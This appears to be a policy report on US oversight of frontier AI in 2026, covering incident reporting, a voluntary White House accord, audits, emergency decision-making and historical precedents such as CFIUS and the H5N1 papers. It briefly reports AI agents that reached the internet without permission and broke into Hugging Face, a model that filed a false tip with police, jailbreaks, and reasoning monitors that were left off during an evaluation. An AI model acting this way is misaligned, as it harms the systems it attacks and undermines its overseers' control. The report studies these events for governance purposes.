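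One of the least harmful incidents had one of the longest reporting delays. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic published its account on October 9, between 70 and 100 days after the tip was submitted. Haiku 4.5 is almost certainly too weak to fall under the June order, so a review reserved for the most capable models would not have covered it.

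### Whether companies have to report

Officials and lawmakers are still debating whether to create a federal reporting duty for AI developers. A House bill introduced on July 23 would require incident reports, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), and the Super Intelligence Force is also to consider the question. According to NSA's *News & Highlights*, the NSA and other agencies published advice in October on preparing for and managing AI incidents, but organisations do not have to follow it.

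General cybersecurity rules require some incidents to be reported. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private in July, and the rule is about attacks on a company's own systems. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to CISA. These duties fall on the organisation that is attacked, not on the developer whose model carried out the attack.

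California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closer. It requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified on that ground. Anthropic's June 30 commitments to tell the federal government about malicious activity and serious jailbreaks seem aimed mainly at what users do with its models.

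A federal reporting deadline might not have made much difference in the Hugging Face case, because such deadlines usually run from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the break-in on July 20, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, and Kratsios had already received a briefing by then. A rule that also covered near misses would have mattered much more. It would have required OpenAI to report in late May or early June that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission, more than a month before they attacked anyone.

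### The White House accord

The White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

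The text is about a page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
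2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and left open the possibility that the four steps could later become law.

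The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit pointed out. It also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the board, and the quoted text does not require anyone to send an audit report to the government or the public.

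Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. The White House announced the dates after the meeting, CNA reported.

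| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

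The dates make the accord easier to check, since whether a company has an auditor on January 1 is a yes-or-no question. The companies are to hire the auditors themselves, which suggests an answer to one of the open questions. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards take effect, and it is still unclear what those standards will require. The board reviews are only an intention, and if they happen at the end of January, their findings will probably come too late for the Super Intelligence Force's own report, due around February 1.

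### The cryptography assessment

At the December meeting, officials and the companies also repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This was a different kind of oversight, in which officials judged what existing models had discovered and advised the public how to respond, without trying to restrict the models.

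On a Monday in the autumn, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in post-quantum cryptography, the newer kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company said nobody could yet use the method in practice. Two days later the government issued two statements that seemed to conflict. In its own statement, the NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it gave a more reassuring assessment.

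The statements are compatible because a threat can be serious without being both immediate and widespread. For example, it might affect only a few systems today, or many systems in ten years. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued that the agencies were answering different questions. Well-designed encryption is safe for now, but spies are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. An organisation that must keep secrets for decades therefore has reason to upgrade its encryption today.

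The basis for the assessment is less clear. The agencies wrote that they made it "in consultation with these technology companies", and the companies had also briefed at least some others in private. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed such a briefing but said he could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Anthropic's announced result concerned the newer encryption, so the NSA's mention of systems in current use suggests that the companies told officials about more than Anthropic had announced. The government's assurance therefore seems to rest partly on undisclosed findings from companies with an interest in how the public reacts.

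That is less worrying here than it would be after a break-in. The NSA has many mathematicians and can check a claimed attack on a cipher without a company's records, whereas officials would need the developer's logs to find out what a model did during a test. Companies also have more reason to disclose a discovery, which makes their models look impressive, than a failure of control. In this case OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies publicly supported the government's advice to upgrade.

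### Self-policing with audits

One argument for self-policing is that developers are best placed to catch a model misbehaving. They have the logs and can stop a test within minutes, faster than any government office could react from outside. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now also expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

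The companies have also disclosed a good deal, although they have no general federal duty to. OpenAI's August report is detailed and often embarrassing. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings the same day. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods, according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

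The critics' best evidence comes from the same incident. OpenAI already had monitors for models' reasoning in July but had not switched them on for this evaluation. Its staff saw warning signs and let the work continue. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. The company had the necessary tools but used poor judgement, which a promise of "robust internal controls" does not prevent.

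Outside auditors could help with part of this. An auditor who asked which tests ran without monitoring might well have found the gap before July. That makes the third layer the most useful part of the accord, if auditors can see internal tests and speak freely about what they find. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow standards backed by federal law and can face penalties if they don't. The accord has no such standards or penalties, so a company that dislikes a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one.

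Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubts that the public should put so much faith in the companies, since the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. That is probably too strong, because better monitoring would have reduced the risk at OpenAI without any new law. But Pascal has a point about incentives, because a developer that pauses its tests delays its own work, while much of the damage from a break-in falls on other companies.

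The critics' strongest argument is about reporting. FedScoop contacted 16 companies in November 2024 about the voluntary commitments they had made under Biden, and only some said explicitly that they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* also cites a review that found progress on testing and security but more work to do on public reporting. The accord could easily repeat that pattern, since it asks companies to find and fix problems but not to tell outsiders about them. If an auditor discovered in early January that a model had broken into a hospital's network, the auditor would report to a board committee that might not meet until the end of the month. The accord would not require the company to tell the hospital or the government.

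## The costs and benefits of deciding fast and in private

There is a good case for letting officials restrict a dangerous model within days and without a public explanation. The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted two days, less time than an agency needs to publish a proposed rule. Describing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and evidence about who wants to use it may be classified. Rules written in advance may also miss the threat. The Biden administration's reporting requirement depended on the computing power used in training, which would have been little help in deciding how to respond to a jailbreak found two days after a release.

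### The theory of emergency decisions

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule built a general theory on this kind of argument in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*. They compared the US government's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 with its response to the 2008 financial crisis. Both times, Congress gave the executive sweeping new powers. They argue that legislators and judges had no real alternative, because they knew how little they understood the threat and the public wanted quick action.

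Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, set out why Congress and the courts should usually defer to the executive in a security emergency. The executive has a chain of command and trained staff, and it can keep secrets. Defenders of this view think fears of abuse are exaggerated, since a President wants to keep voters' support and cannot hide a policy's results, such as whether terrorist attacks happen.

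That last point is weak for AI models. If officials withdraw a model and no attack follows, voters can't tell whether the withdrawal prevented an attack or there was never a danger.

Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, disputes the idea that urgency requires freedom from rules. When his daughter was in a coma after a fall, two nurses preparing a transfusion checked her blood type against the bag, then swapped places and checked it again. They followed this routine even though time was short, because people under pressure make avoidable mistakes. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months of staff adopting a five-step checklist.

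Posner replied that such routines work because one transfusion is much like another. After September 11, officials didn't know how many more attackers were in the country or what they planned, so no existing checklist could help. He thinks rules work well for situations that recur, but that officials need discretion in new ones. He accepts that the case for deference would be weaker after a second attack by al Qaeda, because officials would know more about the threat.

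By that reasoning, officials have less reason to improvise decisions about AI models than they did in the spring. Claude Mythos Preview was arguably a new kind of threat in April, but a narrow jailbreak of a public model in June was foreseeable, since Anthropic had said at the launch that such jailbreaks were likely. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials will face the same decision again and can prepare for it.

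### Secrecy and government by deal

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks studies how secrecy and AI together weaken oversight of the government's own use of AI for national security. Secrecy hides what the agencies do, and the AI is hard to understand even for people allowed to see how it works, so Congress, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general have trouble overseeing that use. Much the same applies to a decision about a model's release. To check such a decision, a member of Congress would have to find out what the NSA had tested and whether the test was any good.

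Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, doubts that secretive agencies will volunteer much. But Patel notes that the government has published redacted opinions of the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance, after Congress required it to review important rulings for possible release. Officials can evidently disclose much of their legal reasoning without exposing their sources.

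Private deals let officials act quickly but limit outside scrutiny. In 2008, officials arranged the sale of the failing bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan and took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, without the usual public notice and comment. *Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2018) defends such deals in a financial crisis, when the benefits of speed often outweigh the drawbacks. It objects to them as an ordinary way of governing because outsiders cannot comment beforehand, courts can rarely review the deals, and companies may be too afraid of reprisal to sue.

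Hasty deals can also outlast the emergency that prompted them. Ten years after the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it had still not found a way to give up control. Anthropic's June 30 commitments could last in the same way, because Lutnick's letter reportedly set no end date for them.

### The risks in 2026

Officials who act within a day may have to rely on one source with its own interests. In June that source was Amazon. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown because it is Anthropic's investor and supplier, which makes its warning more credible. But it also develops models that compete with Anthropic's. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny at the July hearing that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the government's experts added to Amazon's findings before the order.

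Another risk is that nobody knows what standard a model has to meet. Six days after the order, members of the U.S. House of Representatives were still asking Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide. According to Fox Business, officials felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging with them "on a deeper level", which isn't something a developer can test a model against. A vague standard makes it harder for companies to do the bare minimum, but it also rewards those that get on well with officials.

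The government may also treat similar models differently. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the jailbreak technique used on Fable 5 also worked on GPT-5.5, which faced no controls. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The administration's best answer is that Mythos 5 was more capable than its rivals. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came close to matching it two weeks later, the government sent OpenAI a request, while Anthropic was still under an order. Some of that difference is reasonable, because Sol had not yet been released and OpenAI agreed to limit it.

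Unexplained differences invite suspicion of revenge. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the June order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. In March, Judge Rita Lin had written that the Pentagon's measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of revenge, and his lifting the controls after eighteen days is some evidence that he didn't. But he had published no reasons that could have settled the question.

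Private decisions make suspicions of favouritism harder to answer. In February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate the approval of 500,000 advanced AI chips for export to the United Arab Emirates. They cited reports that a senior Emirati official had bought 49 percent of President Trump's cryptocurrency company a few months earlier. These are allegations, and they concern chips rather than models, but the same department decides whether an AI developer needs an export licence.

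An order written in a hurry may also be much wider than the threat, as the June order was. According to Axios, allies lost some of their own cyber capability. Lutnick's later list of approved institutions shows that a narrower order was possible. Officials could fairly say they had no time to draw up such a list on June 12, but one prepared before the launch would have solved that problem, at least for Mythos 5, whose partners Anthropic had already selected.

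The last risk is that officials learn little from their decisions. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not explain what had changed since June 12. Without that explanation, other developers don't know which repair mattered, and a future Commerce Secretary can't judge whether the order was a mistake.

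The August reports on the Hugging Face attack are examples of a useful record. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the government's model reviews, notes that OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and that METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the behaviour of about 1,200 agents from some 1,300 transcripts. Officials have more to keep secret than OpenAI did, but even a classified report would help their successors.

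### A worked example

An invented example shows when a fast decision makes sense. Suppose someone reports a flaw in a model's safeguards, and past experience suggests 10 percent of such flaws are serious. A serious flaw causes 100 units of harm to society for each day the model stays online, and a minor one causes none. Withdrawing the model causes 25 units of harm a day, because businesses and cyber defenders lose a tool they use.

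If *p* is the chance that the flaw is serious, leaving the model online costs 100*p* a day on average. Withdrawal is therefore the better choice when

100*p* > 25, or *p* > 25 percent.

Without a report, the chance is 10 percent and the model should stay online. How far a report raises that chance depends on how often the reporter raises false alarms. Suppose the reporter flags 90 percent of serious flaws and a share *r* of minor ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged flaw is serious is

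*p* = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × *r*).

A report from a nervous reporter who flags half of all minor flaws (*r* = 0.50) raises the chance of a serious flaw to only about 17 percent, so officials should leave the model online. A report from a careful reporter who flags 10 percent (*r* = 0.10) raises it to 50 percent, so officials should withdraw the model. Both reporters catch the same share of serious flaws and may sound equally alarmed on the phone.

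Now suppose repairing the flaw takes ten days, but government testers can examine it in one. Their test identifies 90 percent of serious flaws and labels 10 percent of minor ones as serious. Officials make the better choice for the first day and then follow the test result for the other nine.

| | Nervous reporter | Careful reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flaw is serious | 17% | 50% |
| Best choice without a test | Keep online | Withdraw |
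| Average cost over ten days without a test | 166.7 | 250 |
| Average cost over ten days with a test | 84.2 | 182.5 |
| Value of the test | 82.5 | 67.5 |

With the careful reporter, for example, officials withdraw the model for the first day at a cost of 25. Half the time, the test then finds a serious flaw, and officials keep the model offline for nine more days at a cost of 225. The other half of the time, it finds a minor one. Officials restore the model, but a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw remains, which costs 90 on average over nine days. The expected cost is 25 + 112.5 + 45 = 182.5.

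Officials can act at once and still order a test, so a real emergency is no reason to skip it. But if the testers only read the reporter's findings instead of examining the model themselves, they will probably repeat the reporter's mistakes, and the test will be worth much less than the table suggests.

The argument for speed is strongest when a flaw could do great harm. If a serious flaw does 1,000 units of harm a day, withdrawal is justified once the chance of such a flaw exceeds 2.5 percent, so even the nervous reporter's warning is enough. Some of the disagreement in June probably arose because officials imagined far worse consequences than Anthropic did. But if harm means only what a model adds to existing tools, Anthropic's later comparison with older models suggests that a few more days online would have done little harm. Officials could have checked this quickly by trying Amazon's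 method on other public models.

The example also shows why an order should expire unless someone renews it. Suppose the test finds only a minor flaw, so the chance of a serious one falls to 10 percent. Each further day offline then causes a loss of 25 units to prevent an average loss of 10. But an official who lifts the order too early will be blamed for any attack, while the model's users bear most of the loss from waiting. An open-ended order may therefore stay in force because no official wants to be responsible for ending it. If the order lapses after a few days, officials have to review the new evidence and decide again.

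Expiry dates also carry a risk, because useful measures can lapse through neglect. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but Congress let that protection lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Renewing an order against a model should therefore require only a short written finding from one senior official.

### What record survives

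The records outsiders can get depend on which official took part. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, but not to record phone calls. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The President's closest advisers fall under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act.

| Office | Records law | Open to FOIA requests? | Has an inspector general? |
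|---|---|---|---|
| White House chief of staff | Presidential Records Act | No, until at least five years after the President leaves office | No |
| National Cyber Director; Office of Science and Technology Policy | Federal Records Act | Yes | No |
| Commerce Department, including BIS and CAISI | Federal Records Act | Yes | Yes |
| Treasury | Federal Records Act | Yes | Yes |
| NSA | Federal Records Act | Yes, but most of its work is classified | Yes |

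Officials from several of these offices took part in the June decision, so people on the same call are subject to different rules. The rules for the White House are also in dispute. In April, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. In May, Judge John Bates ordered the White House Office to keep following the act, according to Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. Bates found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying, including for messages on personal devices.

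Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows how FOIA works in practice. On August 7, the group asked four agencies for the review framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. The Office of Science and Technology Policy could not accept the request as an attachment and asked the group to paste it into an email. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the request by September 1. The group sued that day. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the government had reviewed.

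On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that it did provide an index, which agencies use in such lawsuits to describe what they are withholding. The framework turns out to be a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions:

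- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. In August, however, a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Part of it may be classified after all, or officials may have classified it later.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. It normally protects drafts better than a final policy that an agency is already applying, and officials had shown this one to several companies.

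The index also lists a draft executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the signing. Exemption 5 fits that draft much better than it fits the finished framework. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the government to release some of them, but by then more models will probably have gone through the review.

Export-control law also limits what the public can see. The Export Control Reform Act keeps what companies submit in licence applications and related proceedings confidential, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest. Confidentiality makes sense for trade secrets, but is a weaker justification for withholding the government's own reasoning. The public can read the June 12 letter because Bloomberg published it, according to the Harvard Law Review. No comparable document is known for the request to limit GPT-5.6.

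Inspectors general can see far more than the public. Those at Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA can investigate complaints and demand documents from their own agencies, but none has authority over the White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit its model. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

The Export Control Reform Act does not allow BIS to withhold information from Congress, and either the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can request it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies. He can request those letters without the Republican majority's consent. But before a company's confidential submissions can be published, the full committee must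 find that keeping them secret is against the national interest.

### Safeguards that need no new statute

Officials could reduce most of these risks under the powers they already have:

- **Test the claim.** CAISI or the NSA could reproduce a reported flaw before an order, or within three days after one if waiting is too dangerous. The person reporting it should disclose any financial interest in the developer or its rivals.
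- **Compare other models.** Testers could try the same method on similar models. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring recommend equal treatment of companies in similar positions as a limit on government by deal.
- **Write down the reasons.** On the day of the decision, officials could record the evidence, the expected harm, the alternatives and who decided. The record could be classified at first, with a public summary once the developer has fixed the flaw.
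- **Publish the remedy.** Just Security suggested in June that the Commerce Department explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models might face similar restrictions.
- **Start narrow.** BIS could begin with suspicious accounts or particular countries, and exempt the developer's own safety staff and vetted defenders.
- **Set an end date.** BIS could put one in the letter and require a new written finding for each renewal.
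- **Tell Congress.** Officials could brief the leaders of both parties on the responsible committees within a few days, in a classified session if necessary.

These steps would not have prevented a quick response to Fable 5. Officials could have restricted the model on Friday, tested it over the weekend and decided on Monday whether to keep the restriction. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring also favour a waiting period before a deal takes effect, which would suit long-term commitments like Anthropic's better than it would suit an emergency order.

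Self-imposed rules are weak because officials can ignore them. Posner argues that a President's own lawyers and agencies cannot really restrain the President, who can disregard their advice. But he accepts that fixed procedures are useful for lower-level officials who face recurring situations. Lutnick and Kessler are the President's subordinates, so the President could immediately require letters like the one to Anthropic to have other departments' approval, a test and an end date. The President could waive all three requirements just as easily.

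## What happened to earlier informal review systems

The US government has previously used executive orders, agreements and requests to review private business and research. Officials began examining foreign takeovers of American companies this way in 1975, and foreign stakes in telecoms in the late 1990s. Around 1980, cryptographers agreed to send the NSA their papers before publication. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to hold back details of bird flu research. The government had much more legal power in some of these cases than in others, which explains a good deal about how people responded.

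### Foreign takeovers

President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials from several departments, by executive order in May 1975. For more than a decade it followed investment trends but could not enforce anything, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. In 1988, amid concern about Japanese companies buying American defence suppliers, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the President suspend or prohibit a foreign acquisition that might harm national security. The committee itself still operated only under Ford's order until 2007, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Reform* (2008).

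Companies did not have to tell the committee about a deal, but not doing so was risky because the President could undo a purchase after it was completed. Once a company filed a notice, officials had 30 days to look for security problems. If they needed longer, they could open a 45-day investigation, which ended in a report to the President, or let the company withdraw its notice and file again.

Withdrawal became a way around the deadline. *Defense Trade*, a 2002 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised the committee for letting companies withdraw after they had completed a purchase, without interim protection against the risk that had worried officials. The committee's agreements with companies were also vague and did not make anyone responsible for overseeing them. Three years later, GAO was still urging the committee to set dates for refiling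 and track what happened in the meantime.

By then, Presidents had blocked one acquisition in seventeen years, according to GAO. That count understates the committee's influence because it leaves out deals that companies changed or dropped after talking to officials. Congress heard little about those deals because the law required a report only when a case reached the President for a decision, which had happened twice since 1997.

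In 2006 the committee cleared a Dubai company, DP World, to take over operations at several American ports. The public and Congress objected so strongly that the company announced it would sell the operations to an American owner, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. Congress then passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, 32 years after Ford's order. The act gave the committee a basis in statute, required reports to Congress on completed cases and had a lead agency monitor each agreement. Congress ordered further reforms in 2018.

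### Foreign stakes in telecoms

The telecoms review was tied to a licensing requirement from the start. Companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry international calls or land undersea cables in the United States. But the FCC has little security expertise, according to Oriishi (2024), so it sent applications from companies with a foreign owner holding 10 percent or more to other departments. Officials from Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, known informally as Team Telecom, handled the security questions.

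The FCC (2020) described Team Telecom's informal review process in the rule that replaced it. The team asked the applicant about its owners, managers, business plans and network, and the applicant replied without going through FCC staff. If the team had concerns, it negotiated a set of promises, signed either by the applicant alone or by both sides. The team then told the FCC that it did not object as long as the promises became a condition of the licence. A company that broke them could lose the licence or pay a fine.

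The FCC made the final decision but wanted the team's advice first, so an applicant that ignored the questions could expect a long wait. Cooperative applicants also waited a long time, because the team had no deadline. According to Kelley Drye's *FCC Proposes Rules to Expedite Initial Stages of the Team Telecom Application*, the FCC had expected few referrals but referred nearly 20 percent of applications from 2013 to 2015, and reviews took 250 days on average. The recommendation to refuse China Mobile a licence took many years (Morgan Lewis, 2023).

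Officials paid much less attention to companies that already had licences. A Senate investigation found that the government had exercised little or no oversight of Chinese state-owned carriers in the United States for nearly twenty years (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Portman, Carper Applaud FCC Decision to End China Telecom Operations in U.S.*). By 2022 the FCC had revoked the licences of four Chinese companies, including China Telecom and China Unicom.

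President Trump formalized the system in April 2020 with Executive Order 13913. The order makes the Attorney General chair of a new committee, with the power to break tied votes. Officials have 120 days for a first review and 90 more for difficult cases. They must base each recommendation on a written analysis of the risk, and they can reopen existing licences. The chair reports to the President every year, but the order does not require a report to Congress.

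The 120-day clock starts only when the chair decides that the applicant's answers are complete, so officials could keep asking questions for months or years beforehand, as the law firm HWG (2020) warned. In *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai*, the FCC's chairman expected the reform to cut the review time roughly in half, from 260 days to 127. But the 127 days start from complete answers and cover only the committee's review, while the 260 days ran until the FCC's own decision, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

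### Cryptography papers

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts several clumsier attempts at control that preceded the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that papers at its symposium might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Officials withdrew it about two months later, after protests.

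In 1980 the NSA also objected to two research proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, because it thought publishing the results would damage national security. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway, with reporting conditions. Adleman's grant required him to hold back potentially sensitive results for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them.

That year a nine-member group of academics and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, began looking for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

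Under the plan, authors sent a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency was to return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member panel, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even if the panel sided with the NSA, the author could publish.

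The plan required little of researchers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA. The recent secrecy orders had also shown what officials might do without an agreement. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, and the two sides resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage. The good early record did not rule that out. If one paper in 50 were a blockbuster, there would be about a 39 percent chance (0.98^46) of finding none among 46.

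Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. Congress never made review compulsory, but the wider conflict between academics and officials continued. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists review clauses in research contracts and NSA checks on conference material among its causes. Export rules also restricted what researchers could share with foreigners, even at open meetings in the United States.

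### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a scientific meeting that he had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. An expert panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety in such work, but possible misuse of the results "didn't really surface", one member said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

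On December 20 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, recommended that the researchers and journals leave out experimental details. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board feared terrorists might use the details, and that more laboratories would take up the work and make an accident more likely. The recommendation had no legal force, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the NIH agreed with it and that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers. Both researchers criticised the request but complied. They had practical reasons to, since the NIH paid for their work and the journals controlled publication.

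The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The government approved publication in April. Since the board was judging new versions, its reversal doesn't prove that the original request was wrong, but the six votes against Fouchier's paper show that members still disagreed about publishing it.

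The main failure was that officials considered misuse only after the scientists had done the experiments and announced the results, when holding back details could achieve much less. The day before the board's reversal, the government issued a policy under which agencies review the risks of such research when they fund it.

### Deadlines, decision-makers, reports and appeals

| | CFIUS before 2007 | Team Telecom before 2020 | Cryptography papers | H5N1 papers |
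|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could do | Monitor deals; from 1988, the President could block them | Advise the FCC on licences | Ask for changes or delay | Ask journals to omit details |
| Main reason to comply | The President might undo the deal | The company needed a licence | A light burden, after a period of secrecy orders | Pressure from funder and journals |
| Time taken | 30 days, plus 45 for an investigation; refiling restarted the clock | About 250 days on average | Prompt reply, with no fixed limit | 101 days from request to reversal |
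| Known interventions | One deal blocked by 2005; no full count of changed deals | No full count | 2 of about 46 papers | Both papers |
| Final decision | President | FCC | Author | Journals |
| Regular reports to Congress | Only after a presidential decision | None known | None known | None known |
| Appeal | No court review of the President's decision | None within the team's review | Five-member panel | None; the board looked again at revised papers |
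| What followed | 2007 statute | 2020 executive order | No direct successor | Review of research at the funding stage |

A deadline does little if officials can decide when it starts, or restart it by having a company refile. Under the June 2026 order on AI, officials can't set the start date, because the 30 days are counted back from a release date the developer chooses. They can still press the developer to choose a later date.

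The evidence for naming a decision-maker is weaker. The FCC revoked the Chinese companies' licences within two years of the Attorney General becoming chair of Team Telecom, but officials had also just gained a formal procedure for reopening licences, and relations with China had worsened. The evidence is stronger for naming someone to follow up afterwards. CFIUS had agreements that nobody was responsible for checking, and Team Telecom left old licences largely unexamined. Anthropic's June 30 promises to the Commerce Department could also go unchecked.

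Reports to Congress are useful only if they cover what officials usually do. CFIUS settled most cases before they reached the President, so a rule that tied reports to presidential decisions produced only two in about eight years. Similarly, under a rule covering only formal orders, Congress would have learned about the June 12 directive but not about the request to limit GPT-5.6.

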